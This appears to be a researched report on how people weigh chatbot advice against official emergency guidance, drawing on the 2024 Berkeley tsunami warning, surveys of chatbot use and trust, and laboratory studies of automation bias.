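# Trust in Chatbot Advice over Official Guidance during Emergencies

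## What official emergency guidance is and how a chatbot can compete with it

Official emergency guidance is an instruction from a body with legal or professional responsibility for the matter, such as a warning centre, a fire agency, an ambulance dispatcher, a treating clinician or a court. A chatbot is a conversational assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. The term also covers the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. People now ask chatbots many of the questions that official guidance exists to settle, such as whether to go to hospital, whether to leave home ahead of a fire, or how to answer a legal threat. The chatbot's reply may or may not match what the authority has said.

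These questions are emergencies because a wrong answer can do harm before anyone has time to correct it. In a medical emergency, one person may need care within minutes or hours, and the guidance comes from a clinician, a nurse line or a dispatcher. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the chatbot discouraged a man from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. A legal emergency is a short deadline or a sudden use of legal power, such as an eviction notice or a seizure of goods, where one mistake can forfeit a right. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an Australian company lost its chance to challenge a seizure after ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address, and the commissioner refused it more time. A disaster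 emergency threatens many people in one area at once, so a public body has to instruct all of them together. A protective action is anything a person does to avoid the harm, from evacuating to calling an ambulance.

### One warning, step by step

Disaster warnings pass through more people and organizations than a doctor's advice or a court's order, which makes it easier to see where a chatbot can enter the process. At 10:44 a.m. on 5 December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California. The National Tsunami Warning Center, a federal office in Alaska, detected it and by 10:49 had issued a warning for the coast from south of San Francisco into Oregon. To give people as much time as possible, its staff issue the first message from preset criteria and early earthquake readings, before anyone has seen a wave. The Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 1*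 (2024) described its figures as "a rapid preliminary assessment" and added that they might change. By 11:24, *Public Tsunami Message Number 2* (2024) had revised the magnitude and kept the warning in force.

The warning first went out at 10:51 as a Wireless Emergency Alert, a short text that reaches phones in a chosen area without any sign-up. The warning applied to at least 5.3 million people, according to the broadcaster KQED, and the text included the words "You are in danger". In Berkeley, on the east shore of San Francisco Bay, the alert reached nearly the whole city, including the hills. City manager Buddenhagen (2025) explained to the council in *2024 Tsunami Warning* that the Center sends these alerts to whole forecast zones, while a tsunami could flood only a strip along the shore, reaching Seventh Street at the furthest. The city's own instructions about who had to leave came later,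 first on an online map at 11:14, then by phone and text at 11:20, through sirens at 11:24, on the city website at 11:27 and on social media at 11:30.

For 23 minutes, people in Berkeley had an official message about danger but no official answer about whether their street was in the zone. This is the first point at which someone might ask a chatbot.

Milling is researchers' term for the search for confirmation between receiving a warning and acting on it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of decades of research, describes it as happening whatever the hazard, technology or source. People work out what the message means, whether to believe it, whether it applies to them and what to do. They ring relatives and watch the neighbours. *Developing a Community App for Disaster Actions* (Goodrich, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that much of this now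 happens on social media, and that milling delays protective action by minutes to hours. It describes how, during a 2020 wildfire, San Jose residents read evacuation posts from the far side of a mountain range and concluded that they had to leave too.

Better warnings can shorten people's search for more information before they act. The National Academies list five things a warning should contain: what to do, by when, who is in the affected area, what the hazard is and who is issuing the message. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood et al.) found that longer phone alerts made people less inclined to search first. The 10:51 alert was short, and Berkeley residents complained that it didn't give the zone or the expected arrival time.

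The city's survey drew 1,602 replies from people who chose to answer, so it cannot give reliable percentages, but the replies do describe the milling in detail. One resident could not get any official map to load, found one in a YouTube presentation, checked it against information on X and stayed put. Another found that Berkeley's map and the federal tsunami website gave different information about who was in danger, and that the state's page returned an error. Others drove away from streets that were never at risk, and traffic backed up.

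A chatbot fits easily into this search, since a person can type in an address and get a reply about it. The quoted replies from Berkeley mention maps, YouTube and X, so it is only an inference that anyone there used a chatbot. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a 2025 Pew poll in which only 1% of US adults turned first to a chatbot for breaking news. But 28% turned first to a search engine, and some of them will have seen an AI summary at the top of the page. Unlike older forms of milling, asking a chatbot doesn't let people see what others are doing, and people are quicker to act when they see others acting, such as a neighbour loading a car.

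Crews had cleared the waterfront by 11:45. At 11:54 the federal forecasters cancelled the warning, and two minutes later Berkeley's sirens broadcast the evacuation message for the fourth time. The city announced the cancellation on social media at 12:02 and on its map at 12:04, but did not correct its website until 12:17. By then people had new questions about which road to take or whether they could go home, and for some minutes the official channels carried conflicting answers.

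### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot can draw on three kinds of source, and how current the reply is depends almost entirely on which one it uses.

The model's training data, the text it learned from, stops at a cut-off date, usually months before anyone asks the question. That can be good enough for facts that rarely change. California last updated its flood-zone map for Berkeley in 2021, so a model may well have learned roughly where the zone lies, but it cannot have learned about a warning issued two minutes ago. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recommends search tools for getting information newer than the cut-off.

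With web search, a chatbot can look up pages and write its reply from them, but it does not always do so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that ChatGPT "may choose to search the web based on what you ask", or the user can select search. Some workplace accounts search stored copies of pages instead of the live web, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. Even a live search can return outdated pages. Before 11:27 on the morning of the tsunami warning, a search of Berkeley's website would have found no evacuation message. Between 11:54 and 12:17, it would have found one for a warning that no longer existed, so a reply could have quoted the city accurately and still been wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20% of AI assistants' answers about the news.

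An alert feed is a stream of official warnings that software can read as authorities issue and cancel them. Many authorities publish theirs in a shared format, the Common Alerting Protocol. In *Voluntary public alerting is on the rise*, Christian explains how an AI company could use these feeds. The company would collect the alerts, check whether the user is inside the area an alert covers, and pass on the official text without substantive changes. Christian runs a non-profit that operates such feeds, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

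Access to the alert feed makes a large difference to whether a chatbot gives false reassurance. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 69 cases of real US weather alerts through an assistant built on Claude. Without access to the alerts, 26 of the 69 replies (37.7%) implied that there was no danger. With the alerts added and the same instructions, none did. This is because nothing in the model's input shows that an alert is missing, so the model bases its advice on the season and current conditions. The study was small and tested only one model, and the same person built the system and graded the replies.

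A feed does not prevent every error, though. Fadurudeen found that ten "tsunami warnings" in an early version of the data were test messages that the software had classified as real. A feed also passes on the authority's mistakes. In Berkeley, it would have promptly delivered the federal warning to people in the hills, who did not need to move.

Chatbots' access to official alert feeds is also patchy. Google displays active official alerts in its search results, and after false AI answers about a tsunami in July 2025 the company pointed to a dedicated alert box, according to SFGate's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Since March 2026, ChatGPT users can get government weather advisories through an AccuWeather app (AccuWeather, 2026). Android Authority reports that they must first connect the app and then call it up by name, which is a lot to expect of someone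 in an emergency. Even the chatbot of California's own fire agency could not provide evacuation orders in July 2025, The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) found.

### Using, trusting, following and overriding

Writing about chatbots and emergencies often conflates four things. Using a chatbot means asking it a question. Trusting it means expecting its answer to be good enough to rely on. Following it means doing something because the chatbot recommended it. Overriding official guidance means following the chatbot while knowing that the responsible authority has advised something else.

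A hypothetical office worker in the Berkeley flood zone asks a chatbot at 11:25 whether her building is at risk. It answers no, and she stays at her desk. She has used the chatbot, but she may not have followed its advice, because she may have stayed only because her colleagues did. If the city's evacuation order had reached her, she may have overridden it. If she had received only the 10:51 alert, which specified no zone, she was using the chatbot to fill a gap that the authorities had left.

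Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, but a summary from the Social Science Research Council notes that the same research found Americans deeply sceptical of AI. Overriding is the hardest to establish because a researcher has to know what the authority advised, whether the person had received that advice, what the chatbot replied and what the person then did.

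### When a disagreement does harm

Overriding official guidance is not always a mistake, because official guidance is sometimes wrong. All four examples in this table are invented.

| | Official guidance is right | Official guidance is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot is right** | A county orders a valley to evacuate. The chatbot's reply repeats the order and links to the county's map. No harm. | A hospital's discharge sheet has a typing error that multiplies a drug dose by ten. The chatbot's reply is to ring the pharmacist before taking it. Harm if the patient ignores the chatbot. |
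| **Chatbot is wrong** | A nurse line tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. The chatbot's reply is that it sounds like indigestion. Harm if he follows the chatbot. | A town leaves one street off its flood map by mistake. The chatbot's reply, drawn from that map, is that the street is safe. Harm whichever source the resident follows. |

Whether advice was right has to be judged by the best evidence available at the time. If it were judged by whether the danger arrived, every cancelled warning would count as an error, and a chatbot that always answered "no danger" would have an excellent record. Whether a message is right can also depend on who receives it. The federal alert was right for people on Berkeley's shore but wrong for people in the hills.

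Choosing between a chatbot and official guidance changes the outcome only when the two disagree. Following the chatbot when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the source is in the case at hand. But a person in the middle of an emergency cannot tell whether the chatbot is right.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which source to trust when an authority and a chatbot disagree. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the authority is right 95% of the time and the chatbot 90%, and that their errors are independent. The authority alone is right in 9.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.10) and the chatbot alone in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). When they disagree, the authority is therefore right about two times in three, even though their overall accuracy differs by only five percentage points.

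Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, either by following its advice or by missing problems it does not flag. Researchers measured it in laboratory experiments long before chatbots existed. It suggests that some people will accept a chatbot's wrong reply even with a correct official warning in front of them.

### Why official guidance gets special weight, and why people look elsewhere

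One reason to favour an authority over a chatbot when they disagree is that the authority may have local data. On the day of the tsunami warning, officials in San Mateo County considered sounding their sirens but decided against it after the National Weather Service gave them more detail about which coast was at risk (AccessWDUN, 2024). A clinician who has examined the patient has a similar advantage over any source that has only a typed description.

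Coordination also matters, mostly in disasters. "Leave now, to be safe" can be reasonable advice for one household but terrible if ten thousand follow it, and a chatbot that advises each person separately can't account for how many others are leaving. Berkeley's needless evacuees added to the traffic, and evacuees from the shore got moving only after officials had closed the freeway exits into the city. Berkeley has since added a line to its alerts telling people outside the zone to stay off the roads.

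Official bodies are also accountable for their guidance. After the warning, Berkeley published a review of its own response that listed fixes and gave target dates for many of them, though it marked several only as "ongoing". Courts also have legal authority. A court's deadline is binding because the court set it, and a chatbot's contrary answer has no legal force, however well argued.

People still have good reasons to look elsewhere. Official guidance can be late. During the January 2025 Los Angeles fires, western Altadena had received no evacuation warning by just after midnight, although houses there were already reported on fire (Fortune, 2025). Guidance can also be hard to understand. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave things out. It may not be in the reader's language. A US government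 audit summarized by HSToday recommended work on another delivery route for tsunami alerts, partly because it would allow several languages. And some people distrust the sender. Goodrich and colleagues note that people who distrust the police may ignore their evacuation orders, and KQED found that the cancellation in December 2024 led many Californians to dismiss the warning altogether.

Warnings also often fail to answer people's specific questions. People in one Berkeley apartment building wanted to know whether the second floor was high enough. A school in the flood zone had more than 90 children and no vehicles to move them. The city planned to contact such schools directly by May 2025, five months after the warning. A chatbot would have produced an answer that same morning, even if it lacked the local facts to support it.

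## Surveys of who asks chatbots for advice and how far they trust them

Surveys show roughly how many people ask chatbots for advice, who they are and how much they say they trust the answers. The better ones draw a random sample, so their results apply to a whole population within a known margin of error. Others recruit volunteers online, who tend to use technology more than most people. Almost all of these surveys are about everyday life, and only their health questions come close to covering emergencies.

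### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on general use. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and 49% said yes when asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" Of these users, 42% said they ever used chatbots "to get medical advice", which is 20% of all adults. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot. That wording also covers people who had stopped using chatbots, so use has probably grown by more than the 16-point difference.

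More people read AI search summaries than use chatbots. Pew found that 60% of adults ever read the summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure. Only 49% use a chatbot, so at least 11% read AI summaries but say they don't use chatbots. During a tsunami warning, someone in this group could search for their town and read an AI answer they hadn't asked for.

Use falls with age, as the breakdown in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows.

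| Share of US adults who ever use chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| To get medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| To get news | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |

A week after Pew's survey, the health-policy research organization KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults (24 February to 2 March) and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Leaving out mental health lowers this only to 29%, still well above Pew's 20%. The difference is probably due to wording, since "medical advice" sounds like something a doctor gives, while "information or advice" also covers looking up what a blood test measures.

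In the KFF poll, 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. This is the poll's closest measure of emergency use, but KFF did not ask how urgent the decisions were, so the figure does not separate emergencies from minor complaints. Chatbots are also one source among several. In the same poll, 80% had sought health information or advice from a professional and 68% from a search engine.

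Regular use of AI for health information is growing quickly. In a second KFF poll (2026) of 2,480 US adults, conducted in May, 29% said they used it for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that around 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. That figure covers every use, from planning dinner to deciding whether to call an ambulance, so it doesn't show how many people seek advice in emergencies.

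No comparably good figures exist for legal use. Pew asked about nine purposes, including medical advice and companionship, but not legal advice. Court records offer indirect evidence, such as growth in the number of people representing themselves, but they don't show what share of people with an eviction notice ask a chatbot about it.

### How far people say they trust the answers

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 1,036 US adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from "AI, chatbots, or search results" was reliable and accurate, while 49% were not very confident or not at all confident. Only 16% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about health care, down from 26% in 2024.

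A poll by the public relations firm Proof Strategies seems much more favorable to AI. In November 2025, 37% of the 1,501 US adults surveyed said they trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, while 31% said the same of the US government. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* concludes that they do.

British respondents expressed even more trust. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 66.9% trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" to be accurate about health, and 69.0% about legal matters. For both topics, chatbots ranked fourth of the six kinds of source people rated, below experts, online search, and friends and family, but above social media and above newspapers and television. The order was the same for public services and elections, but on climate change chatbots ranked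 above friends and family.

| Survey | What people rated | Result for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US | Confidence that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual | 9% extremely or very confident | 16% highly trust federal information about health care |
| Proof Strategies, in GovTech, US | Whether they trust AI searches to provide reliable information | 37% yes | 31% trust information from the US government |
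| Enock and Margetts, UK | Trust in the accuracy of chatbots' information about health | 66.9% at least somewhat, 18.0% very much | Experts, search, friends and family rank higher |

Much of the gap comes from which answers each headline figure includes as trust. AP-NORC's 9% includes only the top two answers on its scale. Roughly 42% of its respondents were neither highly confident nor doubtful, and adding them brings the share with at least some confidence to about half. The British figure drops from 66.9% to 18.0% if only "very much" counts as trust.

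The surveys also asked about different things. Respondents asked about "AI searches" may have pictured a familiar search page, while AP-NORC combined AI, chatbots and search results in one question. Enock and Margetts asked about one topic at a time, and trust varied widely by topic. Only 37.6% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for advice on personal relationships.

The British percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and 92.7% of their respondents had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study that estimated 58% of the UK public had done so. Weekly users had three to five times the odds of trusting chatbots, so a sample with too many users will overstate trust. The ranking of sources is somewhat more reliable than the percentages because the same people rated every source.

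Questions about "the government" are even vaguer than questions about AI. Someone who distrusts federal inflation statistics may still leave home when the county fire chief tells them to. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (2026) found that 65% of 2,006 registered voters were confident in their local community's ability to respond to a disaster, compared with 55% for their state government and 34% for the federal government. Confidence in the federal government ranged from 63% among Republicans to 11% among Democrats, so a question about "the US government" partly measures opinions of the current administration. Change Research asked about the ability to respond, not trust in warnings, but its results are a good reason not to read the Proof Strategies poll as a preference for chatbots over evacuation orders. None of these polls asked people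 to choose between a chatbot and an official instruction.

### Why people use chatbots they say they don't trust

Part of the explanation is that users and doubters are often different people. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives about 33% of all adults, which is well below the level of trust among the people who use AI for health.

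It is not clear whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use builds trust. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots. But use may also build trust. One person surveyed by Kelley and colleagues checked AI's results at first, then stopped after getting used to it. A single survey cannot separate these explanations because it records trust and use at the same time.

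People also use sources for reasons other than trust. When KFF asked users why they had turned to AI for health, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. About one in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and a similar share cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. The latter was a major reason for 38% of users under 30. Only 18% gave as a major reason that AI was as reliable as a health care provider.

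Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach at once over one they trust more but find harder to reach. A survey of AI users by Japan's Cabinet Office offers some support for this. When respondents chose whom they found easiest to consult, conversational AI came fourth, after a spouse or partner, friends and their mother. The question measured only ease, and a person can find a chatbot easy to talk to without believing everything it produces.

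In an emergency, people may be unable to reach the source they trust more. The closest survey evidence comes from *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used a questionnaire and interviews to study volunteers in Sudan's civil war. The volunteers run Emergency Response Rooms, local groups that provide food, shelter and medical help. Of the 89 who answered the questionnaire, 55.1% had used generative AI in this work, but only 41.6% agreed that its information was usually accurate, and 70.8% agreed that its output usually needed verification. One volunteer said that asking AI would be the quickest option if someone sheltering from the fighting had a seizure and taking her to a doctor would itself put her life at risk.

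Ali and colleagues recruited through the volunteers' own network, so their percentages do not represent all the volunteers, let alone Sudan's population. Their respondents were also responders, who may have more experience judging information in a crisis than the residents they help. Still, the study is direct evidence that people under threat can rely on a tool while doubting it. Ali and colleagues also point out that war made AI most useful in the places where its answers were hardest to verify.

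### What people say about checking

Doubts about a chatbot would be more helpful if they led people to check its answers. Most people do know that the answers can be wrong. In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

They then asked, in an open question, whether people check the results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, often through a search engine. The 75% excludes 613 people who gave no usable answer or never saw the question. The 669 who reported checking are about 45% of everyone surveyed.

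Surveys can find much lower rates of checking when they ask about it differently. When the Cabinet Office asked Japanese users what precautions they take, just over a third said they edit or check AI's answers instead of using them as they are. An open question about checking prompts people to describe times they did it, but this survey included checking alongside other precautions, such as not entering personal information.

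The reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues for not checking are worrying for emergencies. Some said they only used AI for unimportant things, which would not apply to an evacuation. But others trusted the answers or had no time for an extra step, and an emergency leaves even less time. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. As Kelley and colleagues note, this approach misses errors that are hard to spot. A calm, fluent answer that no warning is in force doesn't look suspicious, particularly to someone who hopes it is true.

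A resident who doubts ChatGPT's answer about a flood and searches the web to confirm it may read another AI answer at the top of the results page. If both answers draw on the same outdated page, the second doesn't confirm the first. Calling the county or looking at its live alert page would be a better check.

People are divided on whether they could spot a mistake. In KFF's May poll, 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. In a KFF poll two years earlier, 56% were not confident. In an AP-NORC poll, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. None of these polls tested whether confident people are better at spotting errors. KFF also reports that few social media and AI users take steps to validate what they read, but its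 figures on following up with a doctor or another website cover only social media users.

### Surveys after real disasters

As of December 2026, no good survey appears to have asked residents after a real fire, storm, flood or earthquake whether they had consulted a chatbot. Researchers have run large surveys after disasters but have tended to leave chatbots off the list of answers.

In *Wildfire Survey*, Thomas, Sandlin and Steigerwald (2025) asked 1,360 Los Angeles County residents which sources they had used for information about the January 2025 fires. The respondents came from a randomly recruited panel and were surveyed between 1 February and 30 March. Local television was the most common source (52%), followed by social media (38%), and 25% had used Watch Duty or another fire-tracking app. The list of 20 sources included people's own doctors and two presidents but no chatbot, so respondents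 who had asked ChatGPT about the fires could not report it.

The journalist Pearce, in *Did you use AI during the L.A. wildfires?*, put a form online asking Angelenos how they had used AI during the disaster, or why they had chosen not to. The form could collect useful stories, but it can't show what percentage of Angelenos used AI during the fires, because anyone could fill it in and people with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to do so.

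Even in 2026, when chatbots were far more common, a major Japanese survey on disasters left them out. The Nippon Foundation's *18歳意識調査「第83回」* (2026) asked 4,700 people aged 16 to 19 in July where they would look for local disaster and evacuation information. AI was not an option, although one would expect heavy use in this age group. Television and radio news came first, followed by X, municipal websites and emails, and the messaging app LINE. The survey does show how much room there is for milling, since between 34% and 44% of respondents, depending on sex and type of area, said that if an evacuation order came at night in heavy rain, they would see what was happening around them and what information was available before deciding.

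The tsunami warning of 30 July 2025, when AI tools gave the false answers described in the previous section, would have been a good case to study. Miyagi Prefecture's *津波避難行動と防災意識に関するアンケート調査結果* (2025) reports answers that 4,183 coastal residents gave through an app about a month or two after the warning. Most had learned about the tsunami from television or radio (67.7%) or from an emergency message on their phones (48.8%). These figures don't show whether residents also asked a chatbot what to do.

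Jiji Press' *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto* (2026) reports that after the July 2026 Kumamoto earthquake, a woman at an evacuation centre used generative AI on her phone to build an online information board for people affected. This anecdote is about AI use in a disaster, but she was building a tool, not asking whether to evacuate.

### What a better survey would ask

A useful survey would start with people who had to decide what to do. The Cabinet Office's *カムチャツカ半島付近の地震に伴う津波に関する住民調査*, a plan for a survey about the July 2025 tsunami warning, is a good model. It proposed questioning about 4,000 people in four prefectures who were inside the mapped flood zone when the warning came at 9:40 a.m. Respondents would come from a commercial panel of registered volunteers, so the sample would not be random, but they would all have faced the same warning at the same time.

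Without this kind of targeting, even a large survey would find very few relevant cases. In the Los Angeles survey, about 10% of residents had left home because of the fires, or roughly 136 of the 1,360 respondents. If 5% of those evacuees had asked a chatbot whether to go, that would be about seven people, and perhaps one or none of them would have received an answer that contradicted an official order. The survey would also need to include people who stayed, since false reassurance would have affected them most.

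The order of the questions matters too. A wildfire questionnaire reproduced in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) asks whether officials had notified people before they decided to evacuate or stay. It then asks how far they believed that the fire would damage their home or injure them. "I tried to find more information" is one of the reactions they can choose. Questions about chatbots would fit naturally after that answer:

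- Before you decided to leave or stay, did you ask a chatbot about the danger? Did you read an AI summary above your search results? (These should be separate questions, because many people don't think of a summary as a chatbot.)
- What did you ask, when, and what was the answer? If the conversation is still in your chat history, would you share it?
- Which official messages had reached you by then, and did the chatbot's answer agree with them?
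- Did you check the answer anywhere else before you acted?
- What did you do next, and what were you planning to do before you asked?

The chat history is particularly useful because researchers could compare its timestamps with the official record of warnings to check whether an answer was wrong when the person read it, without relying on anyone's memory. The final question would help separate people who followed a chatbot from those who had already decided what to do.

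### Self-reports and behaviour under threat

Even a well-designed survey would depend on what people noticed and remembered. The 10% who told Pew they were not sure whether they read AI summaries were answering in calm conditions. Someone who searched for a road closure while packing a car may remember only that they "looked it up". People would also answer after learning how things turned out, so someone whose house survived may recall having been surer about staying than they were that night. The survey would also miss anyone who followed a wrong answer and died.

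Figures about what people did after consulting AI are also easy to misread. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor, so about four in ten did not. Some of them may have stayed at home because a chatbot wrongly reassured them. Others had nothing seriously wrong, or were only looking up a word on a test result. Researchers would need to know what the chatbot answered and how ill the person was to tell these cases apart. Randomized trials can measure much more directly whether people follow advice, because the researchers know the right answer.

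Stated trust has a similar weakness. A person who told AP-NORC in August that they were "not very" confident in AI might still act on its answer at night, with smoke outside and nobody answering the phone at the fire agency. Another might be so frightened that they reject a correct answer. Apart from the Sudanese volunteers, almost nobody in these surveys was under threat when they answered, so the percentages don't reveal much about which reaction is more common.

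## Laboratory experiments on following automated advice under stress

In an experiment, researchers control the advice, so they can measure how often people follow it when it is wrong. They can also create stress with a deadline, a second task or a smoke alarm. Most of these experiments used cockpit computers, medical software or robots. Very few used chatbots, so applying the results to someone asking ChatGPT about a wildfire usually takes some inference.

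### Automation bias in the cockpit

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s, when cockpits were acquiring computers that monitored the instruments and told pilots what to do. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, divides its effects into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite contradictory information. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A resident who stays home because a chatbot wrongly told her that no warning was in force has made an error of commission. If she had asked only about road closures and missed the warning because the answer didn't mention it, she would have made an error of omission.

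In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

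| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved students' performance overall but made it much worse when the aid failed. Students with the aid were about as accurate as the aid itself, which was right 88% of the time, even though they could see gauges that were never wrong. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. This fits the surveys in which people use chatbots they say they doubt. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility were particularly likely to follow its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

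In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. Two people reading a chatbot's answer together may likewise be no safer than one, although the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, which was probably distracting.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Disaster survivors might likewise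 remember checking a chatbot's answer when they hadn't, which is another reason for surveys to ask for the chat history.

Students in a simulator have little reason to care about the result, which may exaggerate the effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Someone facing a wildfire has much more at stake than an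 online worker but much less expertise than a radiologist, and none of these studies tested that combination.

### Calculating over-reliance and under-reliance

To separate people who follow advice from those who had already made up their minds, many experiments ask for a decision, show the advice and then ask again. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes two measures based on this design. One is the share of people who correct an initial error after right advice, and the other is the share who keep a right decision after wrong advice. Subtracting each from 1 gives the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance:

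- Over-reliance rate = (people who switch from a right decision to a wrong one after wrong advice) ÷ (everyone who first decided rightly and then received wrong advice)
- Under-reliance rate = (people who keep a wrong decision despite right advice) ÷ (everyone who first decided wrongly and then received right advice)

Suppose two groups of 100 people in a flood exercise must decide whether to leave, and leaving is the right choice. Before getting any advice, 70 people in each group plan to leave. A chatbot then wrongly tells the first group to stay and correctly tells the second group to leave. In the first group, 28 of the 70 who had planned to leave change their minds and stay, so the over-reliance rate is 28 ÷ 70 = 40%. In the second group, 12 of the 30 who had planned to stay still stay, so the under-reliance rate is 12 ÷ 30 = 40%.

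Of the 58 people in the first group who stayed, 30 had never planned to leave. If the researchers had recorded only final decisions, they would have counted all 58 as over-reliant and put the rate at 58%.

Wrong advice turns 28 people in every 100 away from the right decision, while right advice corrects only 18, because most people were right to begin with. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, it helps this group only when 18*p* is greater than 28(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 61%. A chatbot has to be more accurate than this to improve on better official guidance. If a clear official warning had already led 90% of people to the right decision, then at the same rates wrong advice would mislead 36 people in every 100 and right advice would correct only six, so the chatbot would have to be right more than about 86% of the time to help.

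Some experiments record only the final choice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose between two manoeuvres after seeing an automated aid's recommendation. Their choices matched the recommendation on 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, which shows that they sometimes noticed the aid's errors. But 56.6% is not an over-reliance rate in the sense above, because someone guessing at random would have matched the wrong recommendation half the time.

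### How stress could raise or lower reliance

Stress could make people rely more on automated advice, because checking it takes time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when that took extra effort.

Workload could have a similar effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) outlines the theory that time pressure adds to the load on people's attention, leaving less for checking advice. It also notes that people who are less confident in their own judgement tend to seek more advice. Few people would be confident in their judgement during their first tsunami. Fear may also narrow attention, so that someone looking at their phone misses a sign on the wall. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot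 Overtrust During Crises*, built a virtual-reality experiment that can test this by tracking people's eyes.

The evidence for these effects is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less in time-critical situations. Reading advice also takes time, so some people in a hurry may act on their first instinct.

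*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested 120 senior medical students on simulated prescribing software that sometimes gave false alerts. Extra workload did not increase their reliance on the software. They accepted the false alerts 65.8% of the time in simple cases, 53.5% when the experimenters interrupted them and 51.7% in complex cases.

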